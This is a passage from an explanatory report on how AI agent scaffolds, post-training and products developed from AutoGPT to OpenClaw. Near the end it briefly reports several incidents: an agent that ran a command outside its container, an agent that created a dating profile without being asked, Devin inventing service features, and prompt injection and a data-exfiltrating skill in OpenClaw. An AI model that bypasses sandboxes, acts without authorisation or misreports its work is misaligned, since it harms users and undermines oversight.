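Starace's experiment used questions from GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT had done badly in 2023. It compared five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that makes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Every model attempted each question three times in every scaffold. The largest difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2 questions.

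That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference shrinks to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools, although the experiment was meant to keep these the same. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Part of the 28 points may therefore come from the search tool rather than planning.

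Starace had expected the scaffold to matter less for better models, but the results didn't show this. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points across scaffolds on Level 2, but Claude Opus 4.7 varied more than the smaller Claude models, excluding the faulty runs. So a good model may still have a large product overhang for some kinds of work, as Cherny believes today's models do.

Gundlach and colleagues analyzed both price and accuracy in results for 18 models from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Most of these results compare a specialized scaffold with the general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the price of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls by a factor of 10 per year, so a reduction of that size equals about two years of progress in models.

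They also tried to predict the scores statistically. After they controlled for the benchmark and the cost of the run, knowing the scaffold improved their predictions more than knowing the model did. They call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under their guidance. Many of their scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and a specialized scaffold may have been fitted too closely to its benchmark to do as well on others.

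### Why the results differ

Some of these findings seem to contradict each other, but they come from comparisons with different baselines on different tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, METR found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct, while Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 9.5 points over SEAL. A scaffold can look excellent because the alternative is poor. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, noting that many scaffolds would have looked amazing next to a baseline without tools.

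Models can perform much worse in an unsuitable scaffold, which shows that AutoGPT could have hidden much of GPT-4's ability. Commercial scaffolds and simple loops produce similar results, which suggests that, at least for programming, a more elaborate scaffold may add little once a model has a terminal and a complete record of its work. The similar results also make it less likely that working agents depended on the sophisticated features of later products.

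The range of models matters just as much. Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between successful and failed runs each factor explained. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Nearly all the rest was unexplained. The model's share was nine times the scaffold's, but it still looks small next to the gap between Command A and Claude Opus 5.

The model's share of the variance is small because the three models performed similarly. Averaged over the scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 96.2% of the tasks, Kimi K3 97.1% and Inkling 88.5%. The variance of these averages is about 0.0015. For a result that can only be success or failure, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. Here *p* is 0.939, so the total variance is 0.057 and the model's share is 2.6%, close to the published figure.

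Suppose Inkling were replaced with an imaginary model that solves 10% of the tasks in every scaffold. The variance of the models' averages would rise to 0.167, the total variance to 0.218, and the model's share to 76%, even though the scaffolds had not changed. A study of leading models from a single year can therefore find that models hardly matter, even if they would matter more than anything else in a study that went back a few years. The wider range is more relevant to explaining what changed between 2023 and 2025.

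Results also depend on whether researchers measure accuracy or cost. Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent but used half as many tokens in Pi, which would make a large difference to a user's bill. Accuracy and cost both affect whether a model has a product overhang. A better scaffold in 2023 might have made GPT-4 affordable for some jobs it could already do, even if it added little to what GPT-4 could do at any price.

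The kind of task also matters. A model that is fixing code can do nearly everything it needs to in a terminal, including testing the result. GAIA and CORE-Bench also involve web pages, documents and pictures. A scaffold for these tasks has to provide some way to search or to look at an image, and a badly chosen method can lead the model into a bad strategy. This may be one reason that simple coding agents succeeded before general assistants.

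In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 benchmarks to show how much the choice of scaffold can affect a ranking. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most tests include too few scaffolds. A table of agents can therefore help a buyer choose a product even if it is a poor guide to which model is better. The choice of scaffold is less of a concern when the gap is as large as the one between 7.8% and 97%.

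### GPT-4 in a newer scaffold

METR's time horizon measurements are fairly close to a test of GPT-4 in a newer scaffold. In its January 2026 table, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes.

Neither figure comes from AutoGPT. METR has made most of its measurements with the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. Before that, it mainly used Triframe and Modular, and it describes Modular as very similar to ReAct. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, a much later model than GPT-4, so GPT-4's figure most likely comes from a simple loop such as Modular or ReAct. METR's account of its scaffolds doesn't specify which one it used for GPT-4.

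Ord's half-life formula gives a rough idea of how much a better scaffold would have had to improve GPT-4. With a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 would complete a 30-minute task about 0.3% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete it 71% of the time. A scaffold that doubled GPT-4's time horizon to 7 minutes would raise its success rate to only about 5%. To reach 50%, the scaffold would have had to multiply the time horizon by almost nine.

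In METR's comparisons, Claude Code and Codex produced no clear gain, let alone one of that size. But METR tested much stronger models. GPT-4 might have needed more help and gained more from it, as GPT-4 Turbo did from SWE-agent's special commands. METR also didn't design its scaffolds around GPT-4's small context window. A product overhang for half-hour programming jobs therefore looks unlikely but not impossible. It is much more plausible for jobs of a few minutes, because GPT-4 was already completing about half of them in a simple loop.

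### Newer models in AutoGPT

None of these studies ran the opposite experiment, with a recent model in the original AutoGPT or BabyAGI, so any answer has to come from similar programs.

mini-SWE-agent is the best substitute for AutoGPT. Both programs run the same basic loop, and both originally required the model to write its commands in a fixed text format. A recent model can solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified with a program that has fewer features than AutoGPT had, so it didn't need a more elaborate scaffold to become useful. With a clear programming task, it would probably do far better in AutoGPT than GPT-4 did.

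It is hard to guess how much better a recent model would do in AutoGPT. mini-SWE-agent keeps the entire transcript and instructs the model to reproduce the problem and test its repair, while AutoGPT dropped old history and gave no such instructions. A recent model might test its work without being told to, but it can't use a record that the scaffold has deleted unless the model saved a copy. Good models did poorly in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s general-purpose scaffold, which is a reason not to assume that a better model would overcome every fault in AutoGPT.

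The result for BabyAGI is easier to predict, because even the best model of 2026 couldn't look up the weather in San Francisco without a tool. At most, it might report that it had no forecast instead of making one up.

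## How models were trained to act over many steps

Researchers have trained open-weight models further on agent tasks and tested them in the same scaffold before and after. This isolates how much post-training contributes to better agents, which comparisons between released models don't show. In two such experiments, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved rose from 7% to 21% in one and from 23% to 42% in the other.

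### Imitation and compounding errors

Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation. In 2010, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why an imitator can do badly on long tasks even if it rarely makes a first mistake. They recorded a person playing Super Tux Kart, a racing game, and trained a simple controller to predict the player's steering from the image on the screen. The controller then drove by itself on a track floating in space, where a kart that leaves the road falls off.

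The controller kept falling off the road, and training it on recordings of more laps did not help. The player had stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained few examples of steering back from the edge. Once the controller drifted a little, it had few examples to follow, and its next mistake took it closer to the edge. Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller that ended up right against one often stayed stuck there.

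Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would make *T*ε of them on average over *T* steps. But the first mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations in which every remaining step goes wrong. Each of the *T* steps has a probability of at most ε of containing the first mistake, and that mistake can cost at most *T* steps, so the average can reach

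*T* × ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the one before it. An imitator with a 1% error rate would then make 9.4 mistakes on average over 50 steps and about 29 over 100 steps, compared with 0.5 and 1 if the predictions didn't depend on each other.

DAgger lets the controller drive while an expert records how he would have steered at each moment. The program adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the controller after every lap. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track, because the data now included examples of how to recover from the controller's own mistakes.

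Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks AutoGPT and BabyAGI failed much as the kart did. In his account, a small early mistake made the transcript less like GPT-4's training data, which made further mistakes more likely. He sees the same drift in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose during a two-hour conversation in February 2023. Microsoft then limited chats to five rounds. Lee's explanation fits the addition experiment in which wrong answers in the transcript lowered a model's later accuracy, but nobody has tested it on AutoGPT's runs.

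Imitation can avoid this problem. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual measure in language model training, which penalizes a model more when it gave a lower probability to the expert's choice. They proved that if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the effect of mistakes need only grow in proportion to *T*. If the expert's choices vary, as people's do, the quadratic growth can return.

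Foster and colleagues' proof also assumes that the imitator has demonstrations of the task it will perform and can represent the expert's behavior. Web pages probably contained few demonstrations of someone using AutoGPT's commands. Their result therefore doesn't rule out Lee's explanation, but it suggests that good demonstrations of agent tasks could have helped even without a new training method.

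### Reinforcement learning with a test

DAgger needs an expert to correct the learner's mistakes, and there aren't enough people to do this for millions of agent runs. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result, and in programming, tests can provide that score.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) documents such training in detail. The developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and took about 4,500 programming tasks from *R2E-Gym* (2025), a collection in which each task comes with a working copy of the software and its tests. The model had a terminal, a search tool, a file editor and a command to submit its work. Each round of training had four steps:

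1. The program selects 64 tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times in separate copies of the software. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The program runs tests on the edited code. An attempt earns 1 if all of them pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven attempts at the same task.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the text of better attempts more likely and the text of worse attempts less likely.

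In the failing-test job from the beginning of the report, repairing the discount function breaks an invoice function elsewhere. Suppose a model attempts this job eight times. In six attempts, it corrects the discount function, runs only the discount test and submits. The invoice test fails, so these attempts score 0. In the other two, the model runs all the tests before submitting, finds the invoice failure and repairs it, so these attempts score 1.

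For a successful attempt, the average of the other seven rewards is 1/7, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. For a failed attempt, the advantage is 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. If *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i* and *y*ᵢ is the text the model wrote in it, the program changes the weights roughly in the direction

Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *P*(*y*ᵢ),

where ∇ log *P*(*y*ᵢ) is the direction that makes *y*ᵢ more likely. The calculation leaves out text that came from the tools, because the model didn't write it.

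All eight attempts corrected the discount function, so the two increases and six decreases for that step roughly cancel out. Only the successful attempts included running all the tests and repairing the invoice function, so those steps become more likely without anyone having to label them as good. Over thousands of tasks, this can strengthen the general habit of checking for side effects.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that has a 1% chance of success per attempt will get at least one success in only 8% of groups of eight, compared with 83% for a model that has a 20% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model can already do sometimes.

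Rewarding every pass can also reinforce bad behavior. Sometimes the model fixed the problem early and then edited unrelated files until it ran out of steps. To avoid this, the developers ignored attempts that reached the limit on steps, time or context.

During training, the agent began trying unusual inputs and looking for existing tests that its edits might break. It also learned to spend about 2,000 tokens thinking about a difficult step and 100 to 200 on an easy one. The developers chose these examples themselves, but the behavior resembles what AutoGPT's users had wanted from GPT-4.

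### From function calling to agent training

AI companies have documented only part of their move towards this kind of training, so much of it has to be inferred. In June 2023, about eleven weeks after AutoGPT came out, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to request functions in JSON. This feature, called function calling, replaced the formatting instructions in AutoGPT's prompt. It made single requests more reliable, but OpenAI didn't disclose whether the training included long series of requests.

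OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning for chatbots. Raters chose the better of two answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This worked well for making answers helpful and polite, but a rater's preference between two answers doesn't show whether a 50-step job succeeded. Lee reports that companies used most of their computing power for pretraining until 2024, then shifted a growing share to post-training.

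Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and upgraded it that October. The company reported the model's scores and improved self-correction, but not how it trained the model. Lee credits reinforcement learning and cites a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Anthropic used a larger unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, to generate training data and judge Sonnet's output. The report is plausible, but it does not come from Anthropic.

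There is better evidence that the models of mid-2024 made new products possible. Eric Simons, the head of StackBlitz, said in a podcast that his company tried early that year to build a product like Bolt.new, which creates an app from a single prompt, but the models' code was too inaccurate. A few months later, StackBlitz tested the next generation of models, decided the product was feasible, and built it. Simons had an interest in telling a good story about Bolt.new, but this is a rare case of one team trying the same idea with two generations of models. It suggests that the earlier models weren't capable enough, but it doesn't show which part of training fixed that.

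OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did not publish the training tasks. Lee argues that imitation alone would not have been enough, because each additional token would have given the model another chance to go wrong.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers to math and programming problems that software could check. As training went on, R1's responses grew longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps and try alternatives. DeepSeek had not programmed this behavior, though Lee points out that the pretraining text must have included people doing the same. In the addition experiment, R1 completed far more steps than DeepSeek-V3, the same model without the reasoning training. This is good evidence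 that post-training can help a model carry out more steps, at least on a very simple task.

Companies then applied reinforcement learning to agent tasks. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025 with a version of its o3 model trained this way on real programming work. Guo and colleagues list research systems that learned to browse the web, operate a computer or write software in interactive environments. They expect planning, tool use and recovery from errors to move partly from the scaffold into the model's weights. For most commercial models, however, companies haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from agent training.

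### Training experiments with a fixed scaffold

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them in OpenHands, a scaffold with a terminal and a file editor. DeepSWE used R2E-Gym's scaffold. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Further training | Before | After |
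|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Imitation of 491 successful runs | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Same | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Same | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 rounds of reinforcement learning | 23% | 42% |

Pan and colleagues got their 491 runs from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept only runs that passed the tests. The trained models improved by imitating these runs, which is consistent with Foster and colleagues' analysis. But training reduced repetition only modestly in the largest model, which repeated the same action three times in a row in 29% of runs before training and 24% afterwards.

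In one experiment, adding a model's own successful runs to the training data lowered performance. Pan and colleagues collected 868 successful runs by their trained 32B model, added them to the original 491 and trained the base model on the combined set. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, compared with 15.3% after training on the original runs alone. They suggested that a better reinforcement learning method or a stronger starting model might help. DeepSWE, which had both, improved without a teacher model.

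A scaffold can also help a weak model without training. When Pan and colleagues put the untrained 32B model in Moatless Tools, which leads the model through fixed stages, it solved 19.0% of the Lite tasks, more than the 15.3% that the trained model solved in OpenHands. Two rounds of training in Moatless Tools added less than one percentage point. Apparently, a programmer who plans the stages can do some of the planning that a weak model can't.

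DeepSWE also benefited from starting with Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length before acting. When the developers turned this reasoning off, reinforcement learning helped little. They also made little progress when training on tasks from SWE-Gym, where all attempts at a task often failed. Reinforcement learning on suitable tasks nearly doubled this model's score, but the experiment doesn't show that it would turn every model into a good agent.

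### Whether GPT-4 could have been trained into a useful agent

Two studies from October 2023 make it plausible that GPT-4 had a post-training overhang.

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to produce 500 successful question-answering runs with a Google search tool, then trained other models on them. The training raised GPT-3.5's score on HotpotQA from 31.4% to 39.2%, close to the 42.0% that GPT-4 scored in the same kind of loop without further training. When half of the searches returned nothing, the trained GPT-3.5's score fell less, to 33.6%, compared with 20.8% for the untrained model. Each training experiment with GPT-3.5 cost around $10.

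*AgentTuning* (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 models on 1,866 successful agent runs mixed with ordinary instructions. The largest version matched GPT-3.5 on agent tasks and also did well on kinds it had not trained on. So by late 2023, researchers could improve agents considerably without pretraining a new model, though according to Chen and colleagues, few people were studying this kind of training.

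Both studies tested models weaker than GPT-4, though, and GPT-3.5 was the best model Chen and colleagues could train. Llama-2-7B improved its score by 77% and GPT-3.5 by only 25%, so GPT-4 might have gained even less. GPT-4 also had no stronger model to imitate, so OpenAI would have needed human demonstrations or reinforcement learning on GPT-4's own attempts. Pan and colleagues' failed experiment shows that training a model on its own successes was not straightforward even in late 2024, although they tried only a simple method.

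Runnable training tasks were missing too. SWE-bench had 19,008 training tasks, but no working copies of the software in which to run their tests. Pan and colleagues built these for the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. R2E-Gym later generated such tasks automatically. OpenAI could easily have paid for 200 hours of work in 2023, but it would also have had to find out which tasks were suitable. DeepSWE's trouble with SWE-Gym shows that this is harder than collecting many tasks.

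OpenAI could probably have afforded the computing for this kind of training, but most university groups could not. DeepSWE used 64 high-end processors for six days, or 9,216 processor-hours, to train on 102,400 runs (200 rounds of 512 attempts). At $10.50 per run, the cost of the 50-step AutoGPT run described earlier, that many runs with GPT-4 would have cost about $1.1 million at public prices, not counting the cost of changing its weights.

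The harder question is whether the improvement would have been large enough. Under Ord's half-life formula, if training raises success on the same tasks from *S*₁ to *S*₂, it multiplies the time horizon by

ln(*S*₁) / ln(*S*₂).

This calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 for both the rise from 7.0% to 20.6% and the rise from 23% to 42%. The same factor would have extended GPT-4's time horizon from 3.5 minutes to about 6, far short of the almost ninefold increase it needed for half-hour tasks. The calculation is rough, because SWE-bench tasks vary in length and difficulty, and a company could have trained for much longer than these researchers did. R1's improvement over DeepSeek-V3 shows that gains can be far larger.

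A post-training overhang therefore seems likely for jobs of a few minutes, especially where tests could supply the reward. It is possible for longer jobs, but the open experiments don't come close to establishing it. The methods also had to improve. DeepSWE combined several techniques from 2024 and 2025 that made reinforcement learning more stable. Without them, OpenAI might have spent the money in 2023 and got a worse model.

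### Training inside the product's scaffold

A company that owns both a model and an agent product can train the model on runs in that product. DeepSWE did this on a small scale by using the same scaffold and four tools in training and in the final test. Guo and colleagues describe training under realistic conditions as a way to reduce the mismatch between training and actual use.

Such training makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Suppose a scaffold rejects any submission until the agent has run all the tests. After training on many such runs, the model tests its work without being forced to, and the company removes the rule. The new model then does better than the old one did, even with a simpler scaffold. Someone comparing the two would credit the model with the whole improvement, although the old rule helped produce the runs it learned from. The reported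 removal of most of Claude Code's standing instructions could have happened this way, but a generally better model would also need fewer instructions.

A model can also come to depend on the tools it was trained with. That could explain why GPT-5.4 did much worse on CORE-Bench outside OpenAI's Codex, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without records of its training. Any such dependence is not universal, since METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code.

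Guo and colleagues also describe systems that use records of past runs to revise their scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed, and others that update both. They expect the scaffold to keep providing access to tools, saved files and safety controls, however much of its other work the model takes over. A company can therefore improve a product by moving work from the scaffold to the model or back, and the model's version number is a poor guide to where the improvement began.

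### Longer context windows and lower prices

Context windows also grew after 2023. The successful runs in SWE-Gym averaged about 19,000 tokens, more than twice what the standard GPT-4 could take in at once, so its window was an obstacle to this kind of work. But raising the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens improved DeepSWE's performance by 2% or less, and METR's 2023 agents failed even with GPT-4's larger window. Window size therefore can't explain most of the later improvement on short programming tasks, though larger projects may well need more space.

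Lower prices made long runs affordable and made it practical to attempt a task several times. At $10.50 per run, 16 attempts would have cost $168. Extra attempts help the user only if something can tell which one worked. DeepSWE solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task and 59% when another program chose the best of 16. At least one of the 16 was correct on 71% of the tasks, so the program missed some of the correct solutions.

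## Agent products since 2024

By the end of 2023, most people had given up on AutoGPT and BabyAGI, according to Understanding AI. A year later, companies were selling agents that customers kept using. Here, an agent product "works" if users can hand it a task of several steps and get a usable result often enough that they keep using or paying for it.

Coding products met this standard first. The people who built two of them, Claude Code and Bolt.new, have described what they tried and when, which helps separate the model's contribution from the program's.

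### Claude Code

When Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, he had never used the company's API, the interface through which other programs call its models. To learn it, he wrote a small chat program for the terminal, where he didn't have to build a user interface. Then he let the model use tools, mostly out of curiosity. He recalls in *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that he expected the tools to be useless.

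Cherny asked the program what music he was listening to. The model wrote a few lines of AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac programs, and used them to open his music player. Cherny doesn't know AppleScript, and he told Platformer that he wouldn't have thought of writing code to answer the question.

After a conversation about agents with Cat Wu, who became Claude Code's product manager, Cherny gave the model access to his files and a terminal. It started exploring codebases without being told how, according to *Claude Code Changed How I Work (Part 4)*, in a summary of a post by Scott Cunningham. A model with this access can list the files in a folder, open one that looks relevant, see that it uses a function from another file, and open that file next. Cherny says in Latent Space's 2025 interview *Claude Code* that he used the same API as everyone else. Any paying customer could therefore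 have made the same discovery, which is good evidence of a product overhang.

The evidence that the model was initially too weak also comes from Boris Cherny. He says the September prototype "couldn't actually code yet", and that Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of his code even in February 2025, when Anthropic released it to the public. In another interview, summarized in *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), he says the product didn't fit users' needs well in its first months because the model wasn't capable enough.

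Both accounts can be true if they refer to different tasks. Wu was using an early version to analyze data and draw charts. A fifth of Anthropic's engineers started using the program on the day of its internal release, and a few weeks later much of the company used it daily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably explore code and run commands better than existing products allowed, but wasn't yet good enough to write most of a programmer's code.

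Claude Code's share of the work of writing its own code then grew quickly. In the 2025 interview, Cherny estimated the share at about 80%, and Wu added that people reviewed a lot of that code. Cherny told Platformer that by spring 2026 the figure had been 100% for more than six months. Anthropic replaced its models several times in this period, but it also kept rewriting the program, and Cherny says no part of it is more than six months old. So even one team's work on one product doesn't show how much of the change came from the models.

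Cherny's strategy suggests that he expected most of the improvement to come from the model. He says Anthropic builds "for the model six months from now", and he deliberately left out much of the interface and scaffolding that competitors such as Cursor had. However, he is describing his own success in hindsight, and people whose similar strategies failed rarely give interviews about them.

### Bolt.new

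StackBlitz tried the same idea twice within a few months, with different models. It had spent seven years on software that runs a complete programming environment inside a browser tab, and its February 2024 prototype was supposed to write web applications and run them there.

In Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, Eric Simons says that StackBlitz used the best models then available, which he doesn't name. The code wasn't accurate or fast enough unless the program looked up a lot of reference material and put it in the prompt, which caused other problems. So StackBlitz had already tried to compensate for the models' weaknesses with a better scaffold, and it hadn't worked.

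The company set the prototype aside until June, when it got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simons had returned to the prototype by 1 July, according to Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*. Contrary Research calls Sonnet the first model that could make the product work, and dates the launch to October.

The team, the idea and the browser technology stayed the same, so this is some of the most direct evidence that the models of early 2024 were not capable enough. However, StackBlitz also designed a new interface in the summer, and it may have given up on the first version too soon. The job was also demanding, because many of Bolt.new's users can't program and may be unable to repair a nearly right application as a programmer could.

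Simons says that programmers often start an application in Bolt.new and then move the code to an editor such as Cursor, while people who can't program use Bolt.new for everything. He mentions a user named Paul who built an entire customer relationship management system this way.

Bolt.new reached $40 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) within five months. ARR is a month's subscription income multiplied by 12, so the company was taking in about $3.3 million a month. It would have earned $40 million over a year only if its customers had stayed, and many didn't. People were clearly willing to pay for what Bolt.new produced, but many of its first users didn't need a second app. Asplund reports in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* that people building personal apps and side projects left quickly because they could easily switch to a competitor. The company turned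 to business teams instead.

### How the design differs from AutoGPT

Claude Code uses the same loop as AutoGPT, but the program around it requires less of the model in some ways and interferes with it less in others.

| | AutoGPT, April 2023 | Claude Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Any goal, such as raising the user's net worth | A change to one codebase |
| Check on the work | Mostly the model's own opinion | Tests, error messages and a programmer |
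| Approval | Every command, or none in continuous mode | None for reading files; the user decides which other actions need it |
| Full context window | Drops the oldest history | Has the model write a summary and continues from that |
| Notes for later sessions | Vector database | A text file that the program loads automatically |

The most important difference is probably that later agents have a way to check their work. When Cherny has Claude Code write tests, he turns off the approval step and lets it run the tests and revise its work until they pass. Each failure shows the model exactly what is still wrong. AutoGPT could also run code, but people gave it vague goals with no tests.

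AutoGPT also had human approval, but its steps were harder to judge. A programmer can read a proposed edit and see that it is wrong, but it's hard to tell whether a search for "market trends" is a good step towards becoming rich. Claude Code's users can permit certain commands in advance and block others. Cherny thinks it is better to catch a mistake early than to let the model follow it for ten minutes. Alessio, one of his interviewers, gave the example of his own agent, which he always has work in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. One day the container software wasn't running, and the agent decided to run the command outside it.

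Anthropic tried several ways to shorten a long history, such as rewriting old tool requests or cutting old messages, before settling on having the model summarize it. The team also had what Cherny calls "crazy ideas" about memory before choosing the text file. He found that simple methods usually work when the model is good enough.

Other companies prescribed more of the steps the model takes. In January 2024 Qodo, which makes testing tools, published AlphaCodium, a program for solving competitive programming problems. It has the model describe the problem, explain the example tests, propose two or three solutions, rank them and write further tests. The model then revises its code until every test passes. According to Latent Space, AlphaCodium did better than Google DeepMind's AlphaCode. It shows that models at the time could do more when the right program directed them, at least on short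 problems with tests.

A fixed sequence can also hold back a later model that would have chosen a better order. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk, Cherny believes that a general interface gains more from better models than elaborate special-purpose scaffolding does. Neither approach suits every model. Cherny also had the advantage of starting a year and a half after AutoGPT.

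It was also clear what each product was for. Swyx, Latent Space's other host, said in late 2024 that the promise of general-purpose agents had "kind of died", because he doesn't know what to do with one when somebody gives it to him. Qodo's head, Itamar Friedman, added that companies want a separate agent for each job so that each can have different permissions, tools and data. Both men were selling or promoting specialized agents, but buyers at the time did prefer them.

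### Research and computer-use agents

Research agents came soon after the coding products. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity each sell one that spends five to ten minutes searching the web and then writes a detailed report. This work resembles market research, which was the most credible use of AutoGPT. An agent can make some mistakes and still succeed at it, because it can try another search if one returns nothing useful, and a bad page doesn't damage anything.

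An agent's report can't be checked by running tests, however, so the reader has to follow the links to find out whether the sources support it. Even the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* got about one in three GAIA questions wrong, though AutoGPT had failed nearly all of them.

Computer-use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Manus operate programs with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click or text to type, and the scaffold carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. This lets an agent use software without an API, but a simple form may take dozens of steps, and the agent could click the wrong thing at any of them.

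Coding agents also spread to other kinds of work. Fortune (2026) reports that people had used Claude Code to book theater tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants, and that some pointed out it was really a general-purpose agent. In January 2026 Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for people who don't program. It can control files, a browser and other applications.

Cherny tests each new model by having Cowork book his travel. In the best run he had seen, it worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels. He described earlier runs only as "okay". The only mistake in the best run was a hotel at about $5,000 a night, which he had it rebook. That is impressive for an agent, but the mistake could have cost more than all the time saved was worth if he hadn't noticed it.

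### Devin and ChatGPT's agent

Other products launched with similar promises and disappointed many of their early users. Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer. The user assigns it a task and later receives a pull request, a set of code changes for someone to review and accept.

Answer.AI, a research company, tested Devin for a month and published the results in January 2025 as *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks, failed 14, and had unclear results on the other 3. One failed task was to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that didn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features the service didn't have. A programmer watching each step would have stopped it within minutes. The sample is small and Devin has changed since, but the tasks were ordinary jobs chosen by people who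 had nothing to sell. In spring 2025, Latent Space still described the results of agents like Devin as mixed.

OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in July 2025. The Information reported that about 4 million people a week used it soon after the launch, but that the number fell below 1 million within months. OpenAI had strong models, plenty of engineers and access to more users than any start-up, so neither a weak model nor a lack of publicity convincingly explains the drop by itself. Part of the trouble may be that people don't know what to ask a general agent to do, as Swyx had described. People also have little reason to wait ten minutes for an agent to book a restaurant if they can do it themselves in two.

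### OpenClaw

General agents became popular again in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, first published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It runs on the user's own computer and calls a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user writes to it in a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram, and it can have access to email, calendars and other services. Its instructions for particular jobs come from "skills", folders that explain how to do a job and which tools to use.

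OpenClaw is the closest successor to AutoGPT in both design and reception. By 2 March 2026, it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, more than AutoGPT had collected in three years. As with AutoGPT, the star count reflects demand for such an agent rather than how well it worked.

Reports of what OpenClaw can do are more impressive than those about the agents of 2023, but they are still mostly anecdotes. Robots Cooking's *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* repeats one about a user who asked for a restaurant reservation. The booking website had no table, so the agent found and installed voice software, phoned the restaurant and got one. AutoGPT would more likely have searched the website again. The essay concludes that agents now work because the models can find another way when the first attempt fails. That conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a test result, since the author sells managed agents and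 is partly repeating other people's stories.

If the conclusion is right, OpenClaw is some evidence that the models of 2023 weren't capable enough, since a general agent with broad goals became useful once it had better models. But OpenClaw also has written skills, better tools and three more years of other people's experience to draw on, so the model isn't the only difference from AutoGPT. Robots Cooking also observes that OpenClaw's most successful users set it up for particular jobs, such as meal planning or code review, which is the narrowing Friedman had recommended.

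A more capable agent can also do more damage. OpenClaw is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model treats them as if they came from the user. Researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere. A student discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches without being asked. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

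One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that people who can't run a command line shouldn't use it, because it is too dangerous for them. Version 2.0, released that August, was easier to install but left the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, off by default. Users who can't judge the risk therefore have to accept it to get a useful agent. When AutoGPT failed, its users usually lost only money.

### Why coding came first

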